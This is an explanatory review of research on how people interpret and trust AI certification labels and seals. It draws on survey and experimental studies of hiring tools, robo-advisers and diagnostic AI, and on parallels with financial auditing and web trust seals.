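MobileNetV3Small, the program graded A, is wrong about 37% of the time, compared with about 19% for the program graded C. The grade combines four measurements, and MobileNetV3Small earned its A because it is faster and uses much less energy. Someone who took the A to mean "better at recognising pictures" would choose the less accurate program.

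The interviewees liked the labels, but some found parts of them confusing. One compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine and called the design very consumer-friendly, and Fischer and colleagues counted more than 50 remarks about how labels could help with decisions. They also counted 18 remarks showing confusion about robustness, 15 about accuracy, 20 about how the overall grade came about and 14 about the colours. One person could make several of these remarks, so the counts don't show how many people were confused. One interviewee asked what something being green meant for him. Another thought robustness meant that the model rarely hallucinates, but Fischer and colleagues point out that these programs don't have that problem.

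The labels also changed what people talked about. Hardly anyone mentioned energy use when describing what they needed from AI, but once they saw it on the label, they discussed it about as much as accuracy. A label can therefore influence which properties buyers consider important, and buyers may overlook properties that its designers leave out.

The participants were probably more enthusiastic than a wider group would be. The team recruited through mailing lists and social media, which attracts people who already like the idea, and five of the 16 had worked with at least one of the researchers, who were presenting their own invention. A less expert group would probably be more confused, because people with technical backgrounds and an interest in labels should find them easier to read than most buyers would.

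An earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found a similar split between wanting a check and understanding it. Participants wanted verification most for an AI system, but they understood seals about verification the least. The practitioner interviews support this, although the research teams overlap, since Magdalena Wischnewski worked on both studies and on the one by Abdelwahab Gaballah.

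### Who should do the checking

In nearly all the studies, people didn't want AI companies to check themselves. Participants in the UK groups said developers have a financial interest in approving their own products, and they wanted an independent body with enough expertise to do the checking. They cared more about who the body was than about how it worked.

It is less clear which independent body people would prefer. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) surveyed 404 UK adults, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants watched a 90-second introduction to AI and read that the certifier would test AI decisions against international standards. The researchers then assigned each participant one certifier: the government, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a commercial third party, or the company itself through a self-declaration. Participants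 rated from 1 to 7 how much they approved of their assigned certifier for eight uses of AI.

| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| NGO | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| Self-declaration | 4.17 |

The government scored significantly higher than the two for-profit certifiers, but no other difference between certifiers was statistically significant. The government's lead was modest, as a random person who rated it would give a higher score than a random person who rated a for-profit certifier about three times in five. The preference for government appeared for uses in health and public safety, such as reading medical scans and predicting crime, but not for housing and pensions or for mortgages and insurance.

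Participants approved of a company's own declaration about as much as of a paid outside check. This near-tie at the bottom of the table is more relevant to how people interpret certificates. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people may not understand the difference, for instance because they imagine that a self-declaring company has something like an internal ethics board. If so, they are making the same mistake that people make about the CE mark.

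The study's design allows other explanations. All participants read that the certifier would test the AI against international standards, including those assigned the self-declaration. Participants might also have understood the difference between a self-declaration and an outside check, but distrusted any firm that takes money from the company it checks. Finally, each person saw only one option. In a pilot study, 302 people rated all the options in turn, and they separated non-profit certifiers from for-profit ones more clearly. People may be able to tell a self-declaration from an outside check only when they see both. Shoppers usually see one mark at a time, so the main study is closer to their situation.

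In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) ran two conjoint experiments with 203 German participants. In a conjoint experiment, participants judge invented options that differ in several features at once, and the researchers work out how much each feature affected the judgements. The choice of certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy an AI system seemed. The frequency of certification and the criteria had a moderate effect, and self-certification had almost none.

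Later work supports the preference for independent certifiers. According to OwnYourAI, only one lay user in Abdelwahab Gaballah's study backed private companies as certifiers, and experts also worried about conflicts of interest. The practitioners Fischer and colleagues interviewed most often chose an unbiased third party, but they couldn't agree on who that should be. Nearly half raised the possibility of bias, bribery or manipulation, and some preferred open access to the labelling software so that they could check results themselves.

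Later research gives less support to the preference for government. Lay users in the 2026 study rated government agencies highly but put independent organisations and NGOs first. In the United States, *Insights Report 2025* (2025), by the advocacy group Fathom, found that 56% of 2,036 people trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. The question was about governing AI in general, not certifying products, but the result casts doubt on whether a government mark would reassure Americans as it might reassure Britons.

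British opinion is also more divided than the experiment suggests. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 72% of respondents in a 2024 UK survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In a follow-up poll of 1,928 adults in late 2025, 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Many people apparently want the state to regulate AI but doubt that it will be impartial.

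### Product, process or company

Kahdan and colleagues found that, for high-risk uses of AI, participants trusted a certificate for the application itself more than one for the development process or the management system. For low-risk uses, they trusted a certificate for the management system most.

The first of these results is consistent with the other evidence. UK participants found "a certified product" the clearest of the phrases they heard. Both experts and lay users in the 2026 study wanted mandatory, context-specific certification of high-risk AI, with real-world testing. The result also points to a gap between the certification people want and what is available. Hiring is a high-risk use, so people would probably want the hiring tool itself certified, but the best-known AI certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers only the company's management system.

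The low-risk result has less support. In the UK groups, "an AI product developed by a certified AI company" was the least popular phrase, mostly because participants wrongly assumed that the developers would do the checks themselves. An outside auditor examines a company before it gets a management-system certificate. A few people did like the idea of a whole team being involved. The German participants may have reacted differently because they were choosing between certificates with stated features and had less need to guess.

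The experts in Abdelwahab Gaballah's study raised a possibility that none of these options covers. Where AI supports a human decision, as in medicine, they wanted certifiers to assess how the doctor and the system perform together. The same argument applies to hiring. A tool that wrongly rejects very few applicants does more harm if recruiters accept every rejection than if they review the doubtful ones, and testing the software alone would not show what recruiters do.

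## Does a certificate change how far people trust and rely on an AI system?

Recruiters can rely on a certified hiring tool without thinking about what its certificate means. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its outputs or actions, and a certificate could change one without the other. Researchers have tested the effect of certification by telling some people that an AI system is certified, and telling others that it isn't or nothing about certification. In most of these experiments, people answered questions about imaginary systems, but in one they also worked with the system and could see how well it performed.

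### Early experiments

Scharowski et al. followed their interviews with a survey of 302 people whose ages and genders matched the Swiss population. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning routes or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans). For each, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss non-profit foundation developed for digital services in general. A service earns the label by passing an audit against 35 criteria. Finally, participants rated the same two systems again, knowing that both had the label.

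Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use them rose by about 8 and 5 points respectively. The standardised effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, small to medium by the usual convention, but they measure each rise against how much the changes varied from person to person. Measured against how much the original ratings varied, the rise in trust is about 0.3 for both kinds of system. The most striking change was for hiring, where willingness to use the AI rose from 36 to 64 among the 66 people who had picked that use.

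Everyone in this survey rated the same systems twice and answered questions about the label in between. Some probably guessed that the researchers expected the second rating to be higher. The foundation behind the label partly funded the survey but had no role in its design or analysis.

By contrast, a preregistered online experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues a year later found that seals generally had no effect on how much people trusted an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. People may transfer their trust in an institution to the products it approves. But people who trust institutions may also be more trusting in general, so the result doesn't show that a more trusted issuer would have raised trust among the other participants.

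### How much a label adds to stated trust

The three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects. They also avoided one weakness of the Swiss survey, because only some participants saw a label. In the first two experiments, people imagined applying to a company that uses an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. The label was for "trustworthy AI" and came with a short explanation.

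Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales about whether they thought MyJob was competent (cognitive trust), whether they thought it had good intentions and integrity (affective trust), and whether they intended to use systems like it.

The second experiment added a more detailed label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group drew up for the European Commission. The third used only the detailed label. Its sample was much larger and chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, and it also covered AI systems for university admissions, music and television series. The table shows how many points each label added.

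| Experiment | Participants | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple label | 128 | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second, simple label | 232 | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Second, detailed label | (same 232) | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Third, detailed label | 846 | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

All these increases are statistically significant, but their size varies. The simple label added more than twice as much cognitive trust in the second experiment as in the first, although the label and the scenario were the same and both samples were mostly young, well-educated people living in Germany. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals (0.52 to 1.38 and 1.75 to 2.36) don't overlap. The researchers recruited both samples through social media and direct messages, so some participants may have known them or guessed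 what they hoped to find.

The third experiment is the best guide to how the public would react. In that experiment, the detailed label raised cognitive trust by less than a third as much as it did in the second.

Even the third experiment may overstate a label's effect in a shop or on a website. De Almeida and colleagues told participants in the comparison group that some AI systems have a certification label and that this one had not received it. The experiment therefore compared a certified system with an openly uncertified one, but companies rarely advertise that they lack a certificate. The explanation also told participants that the label means a system meets criteria "to be considered trustworthy". Their trust ratings therefore partly measure whether they noticed being told that experts consider the system trustworthy.

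De Almeida and colleagues conclude that labels increase adoption by increasing trust. In the first and third experiments, the label had no significant effect on intention to use beyond its effect through trust. In the second, the rise in trust accounted statistically for about 1.5 of the 2.2 points that the simple label added, and for 2.1 of the 2.5 that the detailed label added. But participants answered the questions about trust and intention to use in one sitting, so we can't tell from the data whether trust came first. Intention to use also matters less for a tool like MyJob than for a music app, because a job applicant usually has no say in which software the employer uses.

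### Investing with a certified adviser

The amount of money people would entrust to an AI system is closer to a measure of reliance. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and being able to give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. For three of the four groups, the adviser was FinBot, software that invests on the client's behalf. One of these groups was told nothing about how FinBot had been checked, another read that TÜV had certified it, and the third read that it had passed formal verification. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

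Formal verification is much stricter than testing because it covers every possible case. Suppose FinBot should recommend low-risk investments to every client who dislikes risk. A verifier writes this requirement as a logical formula about all possible clients, and a program then either proves the formula or finds a client for whom it fails. A proof rules out failures of that kind, provided the formula captures what "low-risk" should mean. It doesn't show that the investments will make money.

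If people responded to how strict a check is, the verified FinBot should have done best.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information about checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither check raised trust in FinBot. Investment also did not differ significantly between the three versions of FinBot, whether the researchers compared averages (*p* = 0.54) or ranks (*p* = 0.42). However, the paper's abstract cites the higher median, and its subtitle is a question about whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior".

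The median is a poor guide here because people tended to type round numbers, such as 50,000 or 80,000, so a few people's answers can move it a long way. The average investment was about €4,300 higher for the verified version than for the unchecked one. But individual investments varied by about €31,000 around the average, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly €3,000 less for the verified version to €12,000 more. The experiment isn't good evidence that verification affects investment, though it can't rule out a modest effect.

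The experiment didn't establish that seals changed what people did with the money. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people noticing, which would explain a change in behaviour without a change in trust, but this explanation is premature. The €100,000 was also imaginary, and people might consider a certificate more carefully if they could lose their own savings.

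The checks made people feel they understood FinBot better. On a five-point scale covering statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works", the average was 2.95 with no information and 3.30 for the verified version. The effect was small but statistically significant. Yet the description told participants only that FinBot's results had a mathematical guarantee, which explains very little about how it chooses investments. Users who feel better informed without knowing much more may be less likely to ask what the check left out.

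### Once people see how the system performs

Half the participants in the investment study later read that their adviser had earned 10% a year over five imaginary years, and half read that it had lost 3% a year. These returns affected trust far more than any certificate did. Trust in the two groups differed by 1.25 standard deviations, a large effect. On a seven-point scale, participants rated successful advisers 4.91 for dependability and unsuccessful ones 3.42.

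People reacted this strongly even though the researchers had told them that market conditions partly determined the returns. Tausch and colleagues find this worrying because one run of returns is weaker evidence of an adviser's quality than a careful check. A certificate that people understood could stop them from abandoning a good system after bad luck or staying with a bad one after good luck, but the certificate in this study did neither to any clear extent.

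In 2026, Magdalena Wischnewski's team had 644 participants use an AI system that identifies bacterial infestations, according to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the team's paper by the AI vendor OwnYourAI. Some participants learned that the system was certified. The system was reliable for some participants and unreliable for others.

Before using it, participants trusted the certified system more (an average rating of 3.53, compared with 3.19) and were less vigilant towards it (3.67, compared with 3.87). OwnYourAI doesn't report how much individual ratings varied, so these averages don't show whether the effects were large. The lower vigilance is still a concern, because a recruiter who is less watchful when she starts using a certified tool may not notice when it wrongly rejects an applicant.

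After participants had used the system, certification no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability mattered most. But certification still affected trust indirectly. When a certified system performed badly, participants felt a greater gap between what they had expected and what they got, which lowered their trust.

Tausch and colleagues had looked for the same backlash and found no clear sign of it. They expected people to lose more trust in a certified or verified adviser than in an unchecked one after an investment loss. Changes in trust differed slightly across the four groups, but no two groups differed significantly. The backlash may depend on first-hand experience, because reading that an imaginary investment fell is less vivid than watching a system give wrong answers.

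The 2026 study also found that participants with an unreliable system followed its *correct* advice more often if it was certified. OwnYourAI presents this as a benefit, in the form of more appropriate reliance, since people can lose out by ignoring good advice from a flawed system. However, someone who accepts everything a system says will also follow all of its correct advice. Certification improves decisions only if it doesn't also make people accept too much wrong advice, and OwnYourAI gives no figure for that effect.

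In a hypothetical case, a recruiter and her hiring tool disagree about 100 applicants. The tool is right about 40 and the recruiter about 60.

| | Tool uncertified | Tool certified |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the tool's correct advice | 20 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| She accepts the tool's wrong advice | 12 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Correct final decisions | 68 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

The certificate makes the user more willing to accept correct advice, which by itself would lead to eight fewer mistakes than she would make without it. But it also makes her more willing to accept wrong advice, so she makes ten more mistakes overall. A study of reliance has to report how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice to show whether a certificate helps.

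### Systems without a certificate

A certificate can also change how people see products that don't have one. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues showed some participants a certified AI system and an uncertified one, and showed others two uncertified ones. They then compared how the two groups rated the system that was uncertified for both groups.

People who had also seen a certified system rated their cognitive trust in the uncertified one at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among people who had not. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. Both differences are small, between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation, and affective trust did not fall significantly. The uncertified system was the same in both groups, so its lower ratings came from people having seen the certified one as well.

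In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria a series of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had labels that graded their trustworthiness as low, intermediate or high. Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with an intermediate grade.

The two results are compatible. Pfeuffer's unlabelled products gave no information about certification, so participants could assume that nobody had assessed them yet. De Almeida and colleagues explicitly stated that a system had not received a certificate, which could suggest that it had been assessed and failed. Pfeuffer and Scharowski et al. both point out that a missing label is usually ambiguous in real life.

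How much less people *should* trust an uncertified product depends on how many makers apply for certification. Suppose half of all hiring tools are acceptable, and a certifier passes 90% of the acceptable tools it examines and 20% of the others. If every maker applies, a certified tool has an 82% chance of being acceptable and an uncertified one has an 11% chance. If only one maker in ten applies, regardless of how good its tool is, a certified tool still has an 82% chance, but an uncertified one has a 48% chance, close to the 50% it would have without certification.

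While certification is voluntary and new, the second case is closer to reality, so the lack of a certificate should count for little. It should count for more if makers of good tools are more likely to apply. The participants in *Beyond Black Boxes* didn't know how many systems had been certified, so marking uncertified ones down slightly wasn't necessarily an overreaction. But doing the same in a market where hardly any companies have applied would penalise many good products. De Almeida and colleagues note that the problem would be worse if certification were slow to reach companies or favoured some over others.

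### Why the results conflict

A seal may increase trust only when people don't already trust a product. Tausch and colleagues report that Wischnewski's team used this idea, known as the "trust tipping point", to explain why seals had no general effect in its 2024 experiment. The idea comes from research on website seals, which raised trust in less trustworthy sites but not in those above a certain threshold.

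The tipping point doesn't fit the other studies well. On a common scale from 0 to 100, trust without a certificate was 54 for FinBot and about 55 for the systems in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues. Certification made no difference to trust in FinBot but added 13 points for the other systems. In the Swiss survey, a label raised trust in low-stakes systems even though it started at 67. The studies asked different questions, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that certification failed to raise trust in FinBot because people already trusted it.

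Trust in the issuer probably matters, given the 2024 result. When Scharowski et al. asked who should award a label, 49% of participants named the government, 37% an NGO and only 5% a company. The experiments in which labels raised trust attributed them to a foundation. However, a well-known issuer isn't enough on its own. Tausch and colleagues chose TÜV because Germans know it from car inspections, but its certificate had no effect on trust in FinBot. People may doubt that a car inspector can judge investment software.

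The evidence is also mixed on whether a label has more effect when the stakes are higher. In the Swiss survey, the label increased trust and willingness to use AI more for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the label had about the same effect for job applications as for music. The estimated difference in its effect on cognitive trust was 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.36.

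The Swiss participants each rated both a high-stakes and a low-stakes system, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently, while each person in the UK experiment saw only one kind. The Swiss participants' low-stakes ratings also started higher, so they had less room to rise. People may want certificates more for important decisions without being more swayed by them, and 63% of the Swiss participants said they would prefer a label on the high-stakes system.

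Differences between attitudes and behaviour might explain some of the conflict, but few studies have measured behaviour. The most suggestive evidence comes from the 2026 study. After people had used the system, certification no longer directly affected how much they said they trusted it, but it still affected whether they followed its advice.

The most convincing explanation for the gap between the MyJob and FinBot results is that the researchers told participants different things about the certificate. Participants who saw the MyJob label read that it stood for trustworthy AI. Participants with the certified FinBot read that TÜV had checked its standards and processes, but that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". After that warning, they had little reason to trust FinBot's investment decisions more.

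If this explanation is right, the lack of an effect on trust in FinBot could mean that people understood its certificate. The experiment can't confirm this, because everyone who saw the certificate also saw the warning. The studies also differed in the task, the issuer and the country.

### When more trust is a mistake

A certificate can justify more trust, so a rise in trust doesn't show that people have misread it. In the hiring-tool example, learning that the tool is certified should make an employer more confident, because the chance that it is acceptable rises from 50% to 82%. Trust is too high only if it exceeds what the certificate and the system's performance justify.

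*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of research on trust in AI. It defines trust calibration as aligning people's trust with what a model can do, and objects that researchers often assess it with overall trust ratings, without objective evidence of performance. The paper's own experiment studied the disclosure of a model's limitations, and had 418 people in the UK judge 15 cases with an AI that classifies skin lesions. A task like this has right and wrong answers, so researchers can check whether people trust the model too much.

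Most of the certificate experiments can't show whether participants trusted the system too much or too little, because MyJob and FinBot are fictional and have no error rate to compare that trust with. A participant whose trust rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale might be overconfident or still too sceptical.

Some results suggest that people may misread the certificate, because trust rose in ways that it didn't clearly support. The Digital Trust Label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Its reliability criteria include keeping the service running, which is different from giving correct answers. Several of Scharowski et al.'s interviewees noticed that the label didn't show how accurate the AI was, and some warned that this could lead to "blind trust". Yet in the survey, the label increased trust in AI for medical diagnosis, where accuracy matters a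 lot. Part of that increase may be reasonable, since patients also care about their data, but a single question about trust can't separate trust in data protection from trust in accuracy.

In interviews, Scharowski et al. compared what 12 people thought each criterion meant with the label's own definition. Eleven indicated that the definition of security covered what they had in mind, but only two did so for fair user interaction. That criterion includes equal treatment of a service's users and a ban on price discrimination based on their data. A job applicant could easily take "fair" to mean that the AI judges candidates fairly, although in hiring the user is usually the employer.

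The rise in affective trust reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* is harder to interpret. The score averaged participants' ratings of six statements. Some were about integrity, which an audit of the company behind the system could partly support. But another was "MyJob cares about my well-being", and no certificate can establish that software cares about anyone. A certificate may give people a generally favourable impression that they apply to every question, including questions the certificate has no bearing on.

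The bacteria study comes closest to showing whether people trust certified systems too much, because the researchers controlled how reliable the system was. Before using an unreliable system, people trusted it more if it was certified, and they felt more let down afterwards. Whether they had misread the certificate depends on what it covered. If it guaranteed a minimum accuracy that the system didn't reach, they were right to expect better and the certificate was wrong. If it covered only how the developer managed risks, they had misread it as a guarantee of accuracy, which nobody had checked.

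## Why is a minimum read as a guarantee?

When a certified system proves unreliable, its users may have expected too much of the certificate, the standard may have required too little, or the certifier may have skipped checks it had promised. Financial auditors face the same problem when the public blames them for a company that collapses soon after a clean audit. Accounting researchers have developed a way to distinguish these explanations, and it can be applied to AI certificates.

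### The expectation gap in auditing

An auditor gives an independent opinion on whether a company's accounts present a true and fair view. When checking for fraud, auditors have to obtain "reasonable assurance", which leaves some chance that they missed a serious misstatement. Many investors want more certainty than that. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews decades of surveys. In one from 1994, 47% of US investors wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and 71% wanted the same assurance about fraud.

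Some people not only want absolute assurance but seem to believe they already have it. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the international accountants' association ACCA, surveyed 11,000 members of the public. According to the trade publication The Accountant, 34% expected auditors to always detect and report fraud, and 55% believed auditors could prevent companies from failing. Only 25% of the UK respondents could correctly define an auditor's role.

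In an influential 1993 study in New Zealand, Brenda Porter defined the expectation gap as the difference between what society expects of auditors and how it thinks they perform. She divided the gap into three parts (Pierce and Kilcommins, 1996, *The Audit Expectations Gap*). The table applies them to a hiring tool whose maker is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard.

| Part of the gap | Meaning in auditing | Example for the hiring tool |
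|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable expectations | People expect something auditors can't reasonably do | An employer expects the tool never to reject a qualified applicant |
| Deficient standards | People reasonably expect a duty that laws and standards don't impose | The employer expects the auditor to have measured the tool's error rate |
| Deficient performance | Auditors neglect an existing duty, or people think they do | The auditor never looks at whether the maker assesses its AI risks |

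Porter attributed 50% of the gap to deficient standards, 34% to unreasonable expectations and 16% to deficient performance. These percentages are shares of a total built up from 30 suggested duties, not shares of people. According to Quick, a later comparison found that unreasonable expectations were the main component in the UK, while deficient standards remained the main one in New Zealand. The split could also differ for AI certificates.

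Porter's categories group people who misread a certificate with people who want the standard to require more. One employer may believe that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors measure error rates, while another knows that they don't and thinks they should. Both expect a duty that the standard doesn't impose, so both fall under Porter's category of deficient standards, but only the first has misread the certificate. Pierce and Kilcommins separate out "user misunderstanding", the difference between the duties auditors have and the duties people think auditors have.

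Problems with AI certification come from the standards as well as from how people interpret them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, reports that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and that more than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. *Mind the Gap*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes the accreditation criteria for AI auditors as still evolving. An employer disappointed by a certified tool may have understood the certificate correctly and have a fair complaint about what it required.

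The clearest case of deficient performance is TRUSTe, a US company that sold privacy seals to websites and promised to recertify each site every year. Visitors who thought the sites were rechecked annually had therefore understood the seal correctly. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had failed to recertify sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The company had to pay $200,000 under a settlement the agency approved (FTC, 2015).

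### How a scale becomes a pass

People misunderstand certificates partly because risk comes in degrees, while most certificates have only two outcomes. Suppose a standard allows hiring tools to wrongly reject at most 0.3% of qualified applicants, and a laboratory can measure the rate exactly. Tool A has a rate of 0.01%, tool B 0.29% and tool C 0.31%. The laboratory certifies A and B and refuses C. B's rate is 29 times A's and almost the same as C's, but an employer who sees only the certificates would group B with A.

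A pass also doesn't show how thoroughly the assessor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing leading AI companies, points out that an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor. The auditor's confidence is therefore separate from the quality of the safeguards, and financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. A logo shows neither confidence nor quality, so readers have to guess at both, and the word "safe", which ISO and IEC warn standards writers about, encourages them to assume the highest level.

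Certifiers may have a commercial reason not to report how well a product did. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites theoretical work which found that, under general conditions, a certifier prefers to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimum. A plain pass puts tool B level with tool A, whereas a published score would show how close B came to failing, so B's maker would have less reason to pay for a score.

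Auditors have a similar problem when they judge whether a company is likely to stay in business. The chance of failure can take any value, but companies either disclose "material uncertainty" or don't. ACCA's *Closing the expectation gap in auditing* (2021) suggests that standard setters consider adding further information to this binary disclosure.

Reducing a scale to a pass loses information, but it is less clear how much this leads people to read certificates as guarantees. Drug approval is also a yes-or-no decision, yet fewer than one in five Americans in the FDA's survey thought an approved drug would cure their condition. Using a grade instead doesn't necessarily help either. Under the energy-style AI labels, the less accurate of two programs got an A because the grade also counted speed and energy use.

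### From one property to another

People also assume that a good result covers properties nobody examined. In the late 1990s, the US and Canadian accounting institutes offered online shops a seal called WebTrust, which covered a shop's business and security practices but not the quality of its goods. The Journal of Accountancy warned accountants that shoppers might wrongly assume the seal guaranteed the goods as well.

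Houston and Taylor (1999), in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust SM Assurances*, tested this with 106 accounting students, who completed a case about a company selling over the internet. The seal made the students think more highly of the product, which it didn't cover, but gave them no extra assurance about the business and security practices it did cover. Perceived product quality was also the most important influence on their willingness to buy from a site with the seal.

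The result is more worrying because accounting students should understand an accountants' seal better than most shoppers do. But this was a single case with a small group of students, so it can't show how often real shoppers make the mistake.

*Signals of Trustworthiness in E-Commerce* (Kimery and McCord, 2006) examined three real seals, TRUSTe (privacy), BBBOnLine (reliability) and VeriSign (security). Participants weren't very familiar with the seals, and their understanding of what each one assured was incomplete and largely inaccurate. They also had trouble remembering which seals they had just seen on a website. People can't be misled by a seal they don't notice, which limits the harm from these misunderstandings.

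The three kinds of seal are easy to mix up. In a guide comparing them, TRUSTe explained that a reliability seal shows that a company is what it says it is, but not how it uses customers' data or whether it gives good service. TRUSTe was selling a competing kind of seal, so it had a reason to stress what the others left out, but its description is plausible.

Professionals make this kind of mistake too. Quick describes a 2012 US study in which many investors, including professionals, wrongly believed that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements. He also describes a British experiment in which reading a longer version of the auditor's report raised MBA students' expectations about matters the report didn't mention, a "halo effect". People may take a detailed account of some checks as a sign that the auditor was thorough about everything.

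This kind of inference is sometimes sensible. A company that pays for a security audit may also take more care over its goods, and an AI developer with a certified management system may test its products better than one without any system, so an employer could reasonably think slightly better of the hiring tool. But she would be wrong to treat the certificate as a measurement of the tool's accuracy, because the link between good management and low error rates might be weak, and for a particular company it might not exist.

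### Leaving the checking to someone else

Shoppers can't test whether a website keeps its promises about their data. The FTC, in a commentary on the TRUSTe case, calls such a promise a "credence claim" and says consumers often rely instead on seals from bodies they trust for their expertise and independence. Employers have a similar problem judging the accuracy of a hiring tool. They never meet the good applicants it rejects, so years of use may not reveal those mistakes.

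Few people look up a certificate, even though doing so is easier than testing a product. Amtivo's *Britain's £5 Billion Trust Problem* (2026) reports a survey of 1,560 UK adults, weighted to match the population. Only 28% had ever checked that a trust mark was genuine, while 55% had not and 17% said they wouldn't know how. Fewer than one in nine respondents checked often enough for Amtivo to call it a habit. Almost a third of those who had checked couldn't remember which mark it was. Amtivo sells certification, so it benefits if people worry about unverified marks, but respondents had no obvious reason to understate how often they check.

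It makes sense not to research the mark on a cheap product. Most people would gain too little from reading about the mark on a £10 toy to justify spending half an hour on it, and participants in the UK focus groups liked being spared such research. The employer has more reason to check, because half an hour is trivial compared with a year of wrongly rejected applicants, but she may bring the habit of not checking with her from ordinary shopping.

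Delegation explains why people don't know what a certificate covers, but not why they overestimate its coverage, because someone who hasn't read a certificate could just as well assume that it covers very little. People who overestimate it must get that idea from something else, such as the look of the mark or the way the seller presents it.

### Looking official

Amtivo also tested whether a professional design is enough to make a mark seem familiar. It showed respondents ten real marks and three it had invented: RESA for electrical safety, UKPAS for plumbing, and TrueReview for consumer reviews. The marks appeared one at a time in random order, and for each, respondents chose one of five answers, ranging from never having seen the mark to having relied on it for an important decision.

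| Mark | Never seen it | Seen it, don't know its meaning | Know its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE / UKCA | 11.9% | 34.3% | 53.9% |
| BSI Kitemark | 31.8% | 21.7% | 46.4% |
| UKPAS (invented) | 78.0% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| TrueReview (invented) | 84.9% | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| RESA (invented) | 85.7% | 8.5% | 5.7% |

The last column is the total for the three answers that implied knowing what the mark meant. Overall, 31.9% of respondents claimed to recognise at least one of the invented marks, and 16.7% claimed to know what at least one meant.

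For each invented mark in Amtivo's survey, between 78% and 86% of people correctly said they had never seen it, and at most 1% said they had relied on it. These results support a milder conclusion than Amtivo's headline that one in three people fell for a fake, since vaguely recognising a logo is very different from hiring a plumber because of it. Some people may also have confused the invented UKPAS with UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body.

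The survey also asked people how confident they were that they could spot a fake. Of those who were very confident, 33.2% claimed to know an invented mark, compared with 9.9% of those who were not at all confident. The figure for the very confident is close to the average for the whole sample, so the least confident group is the unusual one. Amtivo suggests that overconfidence may explain the difference, but the least confident people may simply be more willing to say that they haven't seen something.

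A convincing logo is easy to produce, and Amtivo says that anyone in the UK can set up as a certification body and issue marks. UK law bans firms from displaying a trust mark without authorisation, which protects established marks against copying but doesn't help buyers judge an unfamiliar mark from a new issuer. Many AI certification marks are unfamiliar, so buyers have little to go on except appearance.

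People consider the issuer when they know something about it. *The effects of WebTrust assurance on consumers' web purchase decisions* reports an experiment in which a WebTrust seal had more influence on people's willingness to buy when a large accounting firm had issued it. A large firm has more reputation to lose, though it isn't necessarily a better certifier.

### The logo without its scope

Sellers decide how to present a certificate to buyers, and they have good reason to show the logo and leave out what the certificate covers. Edelman notes that a website can measure what a seal is worth by showing it to some visitors and not to others. TRUSTe advertised its seals with a testimonial from a property website that had seen "an increase in registrations". Listing what TRUSTe hadn't checked would take up space on the page and might reduce that increase.

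TRUSTe told website owners that its seal built confidence. According to Edelman, however, its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications. Few visitors to a certified site can have known this, because hardly anyone reads such terms.

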